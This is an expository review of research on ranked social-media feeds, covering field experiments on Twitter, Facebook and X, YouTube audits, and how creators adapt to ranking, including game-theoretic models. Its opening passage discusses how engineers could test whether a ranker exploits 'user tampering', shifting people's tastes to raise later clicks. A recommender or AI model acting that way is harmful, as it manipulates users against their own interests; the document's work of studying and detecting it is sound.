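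A convincing test would give two groups different rankers for several months and then put both groups on the same feed. If they still responded differently, the rankers would have changed them. In the opening example, people who had seen item B would click on it 70% of the time, and the others 40%. That gap might still mean that people had discovered something they already liked, so the researchers would also need to ask them about it. Google's 2015 work on ads suggests that companies can measure lasting changes like these.

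Engineers could next check whether the ranker gives up immediate engagement to bring about such changes, as it would by showing B to new users. Facebook's notification software already does part of this check by testing whether the system's actions change anything that predicts later reward. If a person's tastes are among those things, the ranker has an incentive to change them. Engineers could test whether it acts on that incentive by retraining the system with the later clicks caused by changed tastes removed from its reward. If the new version stopped showing B to people who had never seen it, the old one had been exploiting user tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense.

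The evidence for an outer loop would be launch records of changes that reduced clicks on people's first visits, regained them later only among people whose tastes had shifted, and were launched because of their effect on total clicks.

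## Field experiments and audits: what ranked feeds do to users

Simulated users change because researchers program them to, so researchers use audits and field experiments to find out whether feeds affect real people. An audit compares what a ranked feed shows with what another feed, usually a chronological one, would have shown. A field experiment randomly assigns people to different feeds and measures how they behave and what they think.

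Field experiments and audits can separate a feed's content effect, which is a change in what people see, from its attitude effect, which is a change in what they think or feel that outlasts the moment of reading. Arguments about feeds often confuse the two, but a feed can have the first without the second. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of a Reddit feed, with the same ten posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place reduced people's odds of picking it by about 40%, though they rarely gave position as a reason. Position made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought the post was.

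### Angrier tweets than people asked for

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranker would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, since someone who follows angry people may see angry tweets even without ranking. Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order.

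| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
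| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed bell curves, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the ranked feed was angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. A difference of 0.24 would put that at 57%. The two feeds' anger ratings overlapped a lot, but the ranked feed's were clearly higher.

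With the ranked feed, readers felt more of every emotion that Milli and colleagues measured, including sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry. They reasoned that platforms test their rankers for retention, and that people should come back to what makes them feel good. Zuckerberg's question to the Los Angeles jury rested on a similar assumption.

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But people wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, so the extra time is poor evidence that ranking gave them the political tweets they wanted. Heavy users may be more content with ranking. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, but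 the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. A feed based on stated preferences could therefore be more pleasant to read but also more one-sided.

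That drawback may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided. They had very few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's ranker had picked about half of them, so a platform with a far larger pool might find civil posts from the other side that people would be happy to see.

The finding about content is solid for Twitter in early 2023, although the participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more of them were Democrats. GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results when it labeled the same tweets. The finding about feelings is narrower. People reported how a tweet made them feel right after reading it, which doesn't show that their opinion of the other side was lower a week later.

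Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, offer a possible explanation for the gap between what people want and what they get. In autumn 2024 they asked 715 American X users about their values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. People's own values had a correlation of +0.30 (on a scale from −1 to 1) with those in posts by accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the ranker made more prominent. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a repeat of the study found a slight match for Republicans.

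People's likes and reposts fitted their values fairly well, but their replies did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions, but Twitter's 2023 formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. If all the other reactions were likes, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total weight. Someone who replies to argue could therefore get more posts to argue with, much as Facebook users did when they commented to complain. Epstein and colleagues say that this explanation still needs a causal test. Their data on personal reactions came from only 149 people.

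### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to test whether months with a different feed change what people think. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave randomly chosen users who had agreed to take part a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram, and compared them with users who kept the normal ranking.

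People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. None of this significantly changed their political knowledge, their positions on issues or their affective polarization, meaning how much they disliked the other party compared with their own.

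A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, left the ranking in place but cut the content 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They saw more content from the other political side and less uncivil language. Eight measures of their attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, did not detectably change.

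In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta altered the ranked feed during the experiment, which is a problem for the comparison. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. The paper by Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. More than half of the experiment took place after election day.

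Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They concluded that the emergency measures might explain a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

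Suppose the ranked feed contained 59.1 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59.1 ÷ 0.76), still 22% lower than the chronological figure. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, their periods did not match exactly, and the start and end dates of most of the 63 changes are not public. A wave of election rumors could also have hidden part of the measures' effect.

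Because of the emergency measures, the researchers spent part of the experiment comparing a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta had made unusually cautious. They found no effect on attitudes, but the experiment can't settle whether there would have been one under Facebook's ordinary ranking. Bagchi and colleagues also cite internal documents and interviews in which some Facebook employees said that the company dropped the measures for the sake of growth. If those employees are right, Facebook again put growth ahead of a fix it knew about.

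*Science*, which had published the original study, published the critique with an editorial and a response from the original researchers, according to Courthouse News. Before the critique appeared, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had drawn reassuring conclusions from the 2023 results. Some of the researchers, the project's independent observer and officials at *Science* had objected that Meta was overstating or mischaracterizing some of the findings, according to the media magazine CJR.

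### Switching X's ranking on and off

The Meta experiment took ranking away from people who already had it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both removing ranking and adding it. X let its users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and 24% of the participants were using the chronological one at the start. In summer 2023 the researchers randomly assigned all participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X was not involved. The main results come from the 4,965 Americans who finished.

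The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who stayed on the same one.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
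| Does not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences from switching on are statistically significant, and none of those from switching off is. Affective polarization and party loyalty did not change in either direction.

To see why, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would have seen in each feed. News outlets supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one. The ranked feed had more posts from political activists (27% compared with 21.5%), more conservative posts (17.1% compared with 14.6%), and only slightly more liberal posts (33% compared with 32%).

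Some of the people who switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists whose posts it showed them. Following an account also adds its posts to the chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people whom the researchers had switched to ranking would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Participants who switched the ranked feed off kept following the same kinds of accounts, which suggests that turning off ranking does not remove the sources it led people to.

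Earlier experiments in which people stopped using Facebook fit this explanation, because people who leave also stop seeing posts from the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment that reduced political polarization and a 2020 experiment that lowered reported support for Trump, though the 2020 result did not meet the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the effects of switching the ranked feed on and switching it off. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. If that effect were fully reversible, switching it off would have moved people 0.12 the other way. Instead, the group that switched off, which was three times as large, moved 0.02 in the conservative direction.

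Differences between the two groups of users are harder to rule out as an explanation. Users of the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for these traits did not remove the contrast, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, might contribute. They also did not switch the ranked feed on and then off again for the same people. Their evidence that the effect lasts comes from people who had already been using the ranked feed for an unspecified time before the study.

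The experiment does not establish whether anyone at X chose this effect. It took place after Elon Musk bought the company, and Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. But they also cite research that found Twitter's ranking already favored right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the shift may be a by-product of promoting whatever engages people, which in that setting happened to be conservative content.

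### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment that changed how X ranked one kind of content and left the rest of the ranking alone. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

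The study ran for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign, and feeds were left unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, so that group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts, which raised exposure to them by 23%. Afterwards people rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

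| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth toward the other party, day after the study | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0–100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness, asked within the feed (0–100) | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

Piccardi and colleagues compare a change of about two degrees to three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The 95% confidence intervals for the two next-day results run from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees and from −4.8 to −0.2, so the true effects could be much smaller. Opposite changes to the feed produced opposite results, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Participants probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74% had noticed no effect of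 the extension on their experience. The changes in emotion had disappeared by the final survey. The changes in warmth lasted at least a day and were not measured after that.

The effect was not proportional to the number of posts. Adding about 11 hostile posts a day made people colder by roughly as much as removing 85 made them warmer. With such wide intervals, this may be due to chance, but it's a reason not to estimate the effect of X's whole ranking by multiplying the number of posts by the change in degrees per post.

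Engagement did not change significantly. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of posts, compared with 5.0% in the control group, and reshared 0.5%, compared with 0.7%. With about 360 people in each group, the formula for sizing A/B tests implies that the study could reliably detect only changes of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more. If people used a feed for an average of 30 minutes a day, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, that would be a change of more than six minutes. The result is therefore consistent with a loss that a platform would consider very large. Extensions of this kind let researchers test new rankings without a company's permission, as the teams in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) later did.

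### YouTube's "rabbit holes"

One of the best-known fears about recommenders is that YouTube leads people step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones. Records of real people's browsing are more useful for testing this than dummy accounts like Facebook's, because they show how people arrive at extreme videos.

Studies have found less evidence than many people feared that recommender systems lead users to extreme content or trap them in filter bubbles, where they see only what they already agree with. Research reviewed by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reach extreme channels through links on other websites or their own subscriptions. Much of the audience for extreme videos therefore seems to have been looking for them. Gauthier and colleagues report that studies of YouTube and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles.

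The X experiment complicates this conclusion because it showed that a ranker can influence whom people follow. If something similar happens on YouTube, some subscriptions that look like free choices began with a recommendation. A link from another website is better evidence than a subscription that YouTube's ranker was not responsible. The audits also describe the recommender as it was when the researchers collected their data. YouTube had changed its metrics several times by 2019, so the audits do not rule out a stronger effect in earlier years.

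### Why the results seem to conflict

Guess and colleagues found no political effects of ranking, Gauthier and colleagues found effects on some views but not on polarization, and Piccardi and colleagues found effects on polarization after a week. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments changed different things and measured different outcomes.

Guess and colleagues only tested switching ranking off. That change was also tested on X, and it had no political effect in either experiment. Nobody has published a comparable test of switching Facebook's ranking on for people who had never had it.

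The platforms also differ in how much politics they contain. Political posts made up about a third of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw on X, and about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected. On Facebook in 2020, political information and news were a small fraction of what people saw, so a change in ranking could affect less political content.

Whether a feed appears to change people's opinions also depends on which opinions are measured. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that views on current events moved and party loyalty did not partly because party loyalty is more settled. Someone who has disliked the other party for twenty years is unlikely to stop because of a new feed, but may not yet have a firm opinion about last month's indictment. Guess and colleagues ran their study in late 2020, at the end of a presidential campaign, when many people had probably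 made up their minds about most of what they were asked.

Feelings toward the other party changed in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment but not in the other two, probably because their change to the feed was more targeted. They removed nearly all of the most hostile political posts, whereas switching between a ranked and a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed had less uncivil language but more untrustworthy content.

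The experiments' lengths explain little of the difference in their results, since the longest of the three found no effect on attitudes and the shortest found an effect on the attitude supposedly hardest to change. But even three months is short for people who have used ranked feeds for ten years.

### What changing one person's feed cannot show

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people, or tens of thousands at most, and left everyone else's unchanged. As in the platforms' own tests of chronological feeds, both groups still read posts written for a ranked feed. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that experiments on individuals' beliefs miss this second effect of ranking, which is that people learn from it what to post.

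Suppose 10% of the posts by accounts a person follows are hostile, and ranking raises the share in their feed to 12%. An experiment that moves this person to a chronological feed will measure a difference of 2 percentage points. But suppose ranking has also made authors more hostile by rewarding hostility, and only 6% of posts would be hostile on a platform without ranking. The full effect of ranking is then 6 points, three times the measured effect. The experiment could also make ranking look worse than it is, if a ranker that favors quality has made authors more careful.

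Effects can also spread between readers. Belén Laspra, a philosopher who also commented for Science Media Centre Spain, notes that journalists and politicians use X heavily and carry what they find there into other media. A person in the chronological group may then hear on the news about a quarrel that X's ranking made prominent. If that changes their mind, the change will count as one that happened without ranking.

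*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) tries to estimate effects on a whole debate. It finds that a chronological feed would consistently make the debate less segregated, and contrasts this with the X experiment, where individuals' polarization did not change. Both findings can be true, because people may mix more with the other side without liking it any better. But the estimate describes what would have happened under a different feed, and no one has tested it by changing an entire platform's feed.

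### How well supported each side effect is

| Alleged side effect | Support | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angrier, more hostile political posts in the feed | Strong for Twitter in 2023 | Direct comparison with each user's chronological feed |
| Political posts that users say they do not want | Fairly strong for Twitter in 2023 | Same comparison, though people judged tweets in a survey |
| New and lasting choices of whom to follow | Moderate | One randomized experiment on X; how long they last is partly inferred |
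| More conservative views on some current issues | Moderate | The same experiment; one country, one summer |
| Colder feelings toward the other party from hostile posts | Moderate | Effects in both directions, but over one week and with wide margins |
| Greater dislike of the other party from ranking as a whole | Weak | No effect on Facebook, Instagram or X |
| More exposure to misinformation | Mixed | Facebook's ranked feed contained less of it in 2020, partly because of emergency measures |
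| YouTube leading many ordinary viewers to extreme videos | Weak | Many viewers arrive through links and subscriptions |
| A more polarized society | Untested | Experiments changed individual feeds only |
| Effects of many years of use | Untested | The longest of these experiments lasted three months |

The mixed evidence on misinformation shows why the word "algorithm" is too broad for these questions. The weights that spread false content on Facebook and the emergency measures that apparently reduced it were all settings of a ranked feed. A chronological feed cannot favor reliable sources, so it can easily contain more misinformation than one ranked to limit it.

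The fourth premise of the precedent argument requires real side effects, and the content effects on Twitter qualify. Testing the more alarming claims about whole societies requires a different kind of experiment. A platform could change the ranking for everyone in some randomly chosen regions or language communities, leave it unchanged in others, and compare what people post and think a year or more later. Facebook's changes in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, can't replace such an experiment because those countries differ too much from the rest.

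## Studies of creators and publishers who adapt to ranking

Creators (here including publishers and political parties as well as YouTubers) can adapt to a ranking formula without knowing what the formula is. They try different kinds of post, see which ones bring reach or income, and make more of those. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, point out that YouTube pays creators roughly in proportion to views and gives them detailed figures on who watched and how they found the video, so ambitious creators can improve their reach by trial and error.

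Suppose a party posts equal numbers of positive and negative messages, and each negative post reaches four times as many people as a positive one. If its staff divide next month's posts in proportion to reach, 80% will be negative. If they do the same the month after, 94% will be. This can happen even if nobody on the staff wants a nastier debate or knows why the negative posts did better.

The ranker then trains on reactions to the new mix of posts. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) treats the recommender, its users and its creators as one system of linked feedback loops. In an experiment, a short-video platform promoted "sleep reminder" videos to reduce late-night use, but late-night engagement rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*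 (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) explains that the campaign exposed a demand for such videos that ordinary behavior had not revealed, and that the ranker learned to serve it. The platform chose these videos, but a genre that creators discover themselves could retrain a ranker in the same way.

### Publishers and parties after Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook began ranking for comments and reshares in January 2018. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was going viral. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on self-care and animals were struggling. Peretti wrote that staff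 felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", according to internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed.

BuzzFeed had its own interests to defend, since its traffic in the first half of 2018 was 13% lower than in the previous six months. Traffic fell 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for local forums. Facebook had warned publishers to expect losses because it was making room for posts from friends and family. The losses probably strengthened the incentive that Peretti described, since posts that started arguments were among the few that still reached many people.

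Political parties reported the same pressure. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had increased its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%, explicitly because of the new ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, "but ultimately 'you use what works'". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed policy positions to do better on Facebook.

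These reports are unusually direct evidence of motive, because the people who changed their posts gave the reason themselves, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the effect was. The 80% figure is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behavior, and events outside Facebook were also making politics angrier. For example, Hagey and Horwitz cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish public pages about social and political debate, but it came in the 15 months after violent clashes over Catalan separatism.

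Outside researchers compared local Republican and Democratic parties' pages on Facebook and Twitter from 2016 to 2021. By autumn 2018, engagement with the Republican pages had jumped on Facebook but not on Twitter, although the Democrats posted more. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that Meta called a link to Facebook's 2018 ranking change "implausible" and blamed a divisive election cycle. An election should affect both platforms, so the Twitter comparison partly answers Meta's objection, though the platforms' users differ. The researchers said they could not identify the cause without access to the algorithm. They measured how people responded to the parties' pages and did not test whether the parties changed what they wrote.

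A year after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that engagement with news on Facebook was 50% higher than in 2018 but only about 10% higher than in 2017, so most of the increase was a recovery from a low year. NewsWhip also found that angry reactions dominated political content. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry … News Feed* (2019) adds that this content might have risen even if ranking had not promoted it.

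Falling advertising income is another possible cause. A publisher short of money has a reason to seek easy attention on every platform, whatever Facebook's formula. If falling income were the only cause, the publisher's posts should have become angrier on every platform at about the same time. None of these accounts compares what one publisher or party posted on Facebook with what it posted elsewhere, which would be a fairly simple way to tell the two explanations apart.

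### Likes as lessons in outrage

Ordinary users also adapt in response to approval. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users and ran two experiments with 240 people. They trained software to recognize moral outrage in tweets and found that users who got more likes and shares for outrage went on to express more of it. The British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* (2021) describes the likes and shares as a reward that "teaches" people to repeat themselves.

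People in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, but members of moderate networks responded more strongly to rewards such as likes, according to Axios' *Online outrage's feedback loop* (2021). One likely reason is that people in extreme networks already see outrage all around them, so they don't need likes to know it is welcome.

Brady and colleagues found that approval shapes what people post, but they did not vary the ranking, so their results do not show that a ranker also does. A ranker could strengthen the effect of approval by showing an outraged post to more people who might like it. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed favored angry tweets.

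### Watch time and the ten-minute video

When YouTube switched from ranking for clicks to ranking for watch time in 2012, some creators guessed wrong about the new formula. They either shortened their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of each one, or lengthened them to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics could backfire, because it was counting how much a video added to the whole viewing session.

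In later years, longer videos did better. In Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm*, a strategist at one video network said 10 to 16 minutes had become the "sweet spot", and an executive at another said their company was pursuing watch time because YouTube favored it. But longer videos could also carry more advertising, since a YouTuber could put only one ad break in a video shorter than ten minutes and any number in a longer one.

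Kerkhof (2021), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, used YouTube's ten-minute threshold for extra ads to isolate the effect of money. Many YouTubers did not know about the threshold until November 2015, when a new tool for placing ads made it obvious. Creators whose videos already ran for eight or nine minutes could reach ten much more easily than those who made three-minute videos. Kerkhof therefore used the length of each creator's earlier videos to predict who would gain the option of more ads, and tracked their content before and after the change. This avoids simply comparing creators who care more about ad money with those who care less.

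Kerkhof studied about a million videos by German YouTubers and found that being able to show more ads made creators 20 percentage points less likely to cover mainstream subjects, a fall of about half. Kerkhof attributes this to competition, because viewers dislike ads and can easily switch to a channel with fewer if a hundred channels cover the same popular game. A channel with an unusual subject can show more ads before people leave. The effect came from channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, which had enough ad income to make a change worthwhile. Their videos got more views but a smaller share of likes.

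So a payment rule changed what people made, even with no change in ranking. It also pushed them toward variety, whereas critics usually expect advertising to make everyone copy the same popular material. YouTube later lowered the threshold to eight minutes, according to PremiumBeat, a video-production blog, which noted that many videos had been ending just after the ten-minute mark. Because the payment rule also encouraged longer videos, their length can't be attributed entirely to watch-time ranking.

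### News outlets lose their reach

Facebook later reduced the reach of news much further than in 2018. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organizations from January 2016 to February 2025. Average reactions per post fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024. Reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League, rose by 78% over the same period.

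Talaga and colleagues checked several other possible causes of the drop in reactions to news on Facebook. Facebook had not lost users, people had not stopped following the news in general, and reactions to news had not fallen in the same way on other platforms. Low-quality outlets lost the most and also gained the most after January 2025, when Meta stopped limiting political content. The drop is hard to attribute to audience demand because it reversed when the policy did, although reactions had begun to recover around the presidential election shortly before.

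The outlets' output stayed stable or grew, and from week to week it had almost no correlation with the reactions their posts received. This is evidence against the simplest version of the adaptation story, in which creators put their effort wherever they can reach the most people. Posting a link to an existing article takes almost no effort, so the outlets had little to gain by stopping. Monthly visits to some of the outlets' websites also held fairly steady, which suggests that by then these outlets depended less on Facebook than Topix had. The post counts don't show whether the outlets changed their headlines or subjects.

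### Games between creators

Formal models help explain why adaptation leads to copying in some settings and to niches or clickbait in others. In these models, creators are players in a game, and the predicted outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no creator can gain by changing only their own.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) gives a small example with two creators and three users. The first creator can make item A or item B, and the second can make only item C. Each user's satisfaction with an item is given as a number.

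| Item | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (first creator) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B (first creator) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C (second creator) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The platform shows each user the better of the two available items, and a creator earns one unit per user reached. With A, the first creator narrowly beats C for users 2 and 3 and earns 2. With B, the creator would win only user 3 and earn 1. The creator therefore makes A, and the users' total satisfaction is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.0. With B it would have been 2.6. The ranker gives every user the best item available, but it leads the creator to make the item that leaves users less satisfied overall.

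Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz propose showing items with probabilities that reflect how much each creator adds to a user's satisfaction, and sometimes showing nothing. In the example, the first creator would then expect 0.7 displays from A and 1.6 from B, so would make B. Total expected satisfaction would be about 2.1, even if a blank space is worth nothing. Few companies would deliberately leave a slot empty, but Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that no rule that always shows something can both meet their fairness conditions, such as favoring the most satisfying item, and guarantee a stable outcome.

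**Sameness or specialization.** Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, let creators choose both the genre and the quality of what they make. The game has three parts:

- **Players.** Two or more creators each make one item. An item is a list of numbers, such as its amounts of comedy and drama, and the platform shows each user the item that best matches that user's tastes.
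- **Payoffs.** A creator earns the number of users won, minus a cost of ‖p‖^β. Here ‖p‖ is the item's overall size, or quality, and β sets how steeply costs rise with it.
- **Equilibrium.** Creators choose at random from a range of items, because if two of them always tied, either could win by being slightly better.

With one user, two creators and β = 1, each creator picks a quality at random between 0 and 1. An item of quality 0.6 wins 60% of the time and costs 0.6, so it earns nothing on average. The same is true of every other quality in the range, so neither creator has a reason to change.

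Now suppose one user wants only comedy and another only drama. Pleasing one of them to degree 1 costs 1. If size is the ordinary length of the list, √(comedy² + drama²), then pleasing both with a single item costs 2^(β/2). That is 1.41 at β = 1, 2 at β = 2 and 4 at β = 4. Below β = 2, one comedy-drama is cheaper than a comedy and a drama made separately, so everyone can settle on the same genre. Above it, creators specialize. For two equally large groups of users whose tastes lie at an angle θ, the threshold is

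β* = 2 ÷ (1 − cos θ)

"Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems" models when creators specialize in different genres. They do so when the exponent that sets how steeply production costs rise with quality is above a threshold. For two equal groups of users, the threshold is 2 if the angle between their tastes is 90 degrees and 4 if it is 60 degrees, because people with similar tastes are easier to please together. Creators who all make one genre compete their profits down to zero, while specialists can earn a profit, much as Kerkhof's YouTubers did by moving into niches.

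In the model by Hron and colleagues, creators also respond to how often the ranker tries out lower-scoring items. If it does so often, they make broadly appealing content, and if it nearly always shows the top item, they specialize. An engineer might change this setting only to collect better training data, not to influence creators.

**Clickbait.** Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let creators spend effort on quality, q, and on tricks, g, such as sensational headlines. One version of their example has these formulas:

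Engagement = q + g

Benefit to the user = 1 + q − g

Cost to the creator = q + 0.1g

Two creators compete for a prize of 1, which goes to the creator whose item gets the most engagement. The user leaves if the benefit of an item falls below zero. Tricks take little effort, so each creator uses as many as the user will tolerate. An item with up to one unit of tricks (g = 1) needs no quality to keep the user, but each unit beyond that requires another unit of quality. The items with the most tricks therefore also have the highest quality, but they leave the user no better off than if they had stayed away.

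At equilibrium the user's average benefit is about 0.003. If the platform picked items at random, creators would have no reason to invest in quality or tricks, and the benefit would be 1. Ranking by quality would give about 1.67, but a platform cannot observe quality directly. The random feed does well because the example assumes that a post made with no effort is worth 1 to the user. If such posts were worthless, the random feed would lose its advantage.

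Making tricks more expensive can lower quality. If their cost rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per unit, the highest quality that any creator finds worth making falls from 0.82 to 0.33, because creators never spend more than the prize is worth and more of that money now goes on tricks.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and tricks in the Twitter data that Milli and colleagues had collected, using likes to measure quality and anger to measure tricks. Angrier tweets got more likes, but the correlation was weak (0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one). Likes are a doubtful measure of quality if people also like tweets for their anger.

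### Paying for reach, and machine-made posts

Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) show in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* that a platform funded by advertising may do best by recommending some posts that viewers would rather not see, because the exposure rewards the creators of those posts and keeps them producing. In their model this happens even when the platform knows exactly what viewers want, so better prediction would not prevent it.

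Generative AI reduces the number of views that anyone paid by reach needs to cover their costs. Kerkhof cites anecdotal estimates that YouTubers earned three to five dollars per thousand views for each ad. At four dollars, a video that costs $200 to make needs 50,000 views to break even with one ad. If software makes it for a dollar, 250 views are enough. A producer can then upload hundreds of variants, lose money on most of them and copy the few that succeed, much as platforms run their own experiments.

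In a 2024 study of 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images, Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein found that Facebook was recommending such images to people who did not follow the pages. The motive seemed to be profit or popularity, not politics. In 2025, the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and classed 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown as low-quality AI content. One new account is weak evidence of what regular users see, but the test shows that YouTube can recommend such videos to a viewer without any viewing history.

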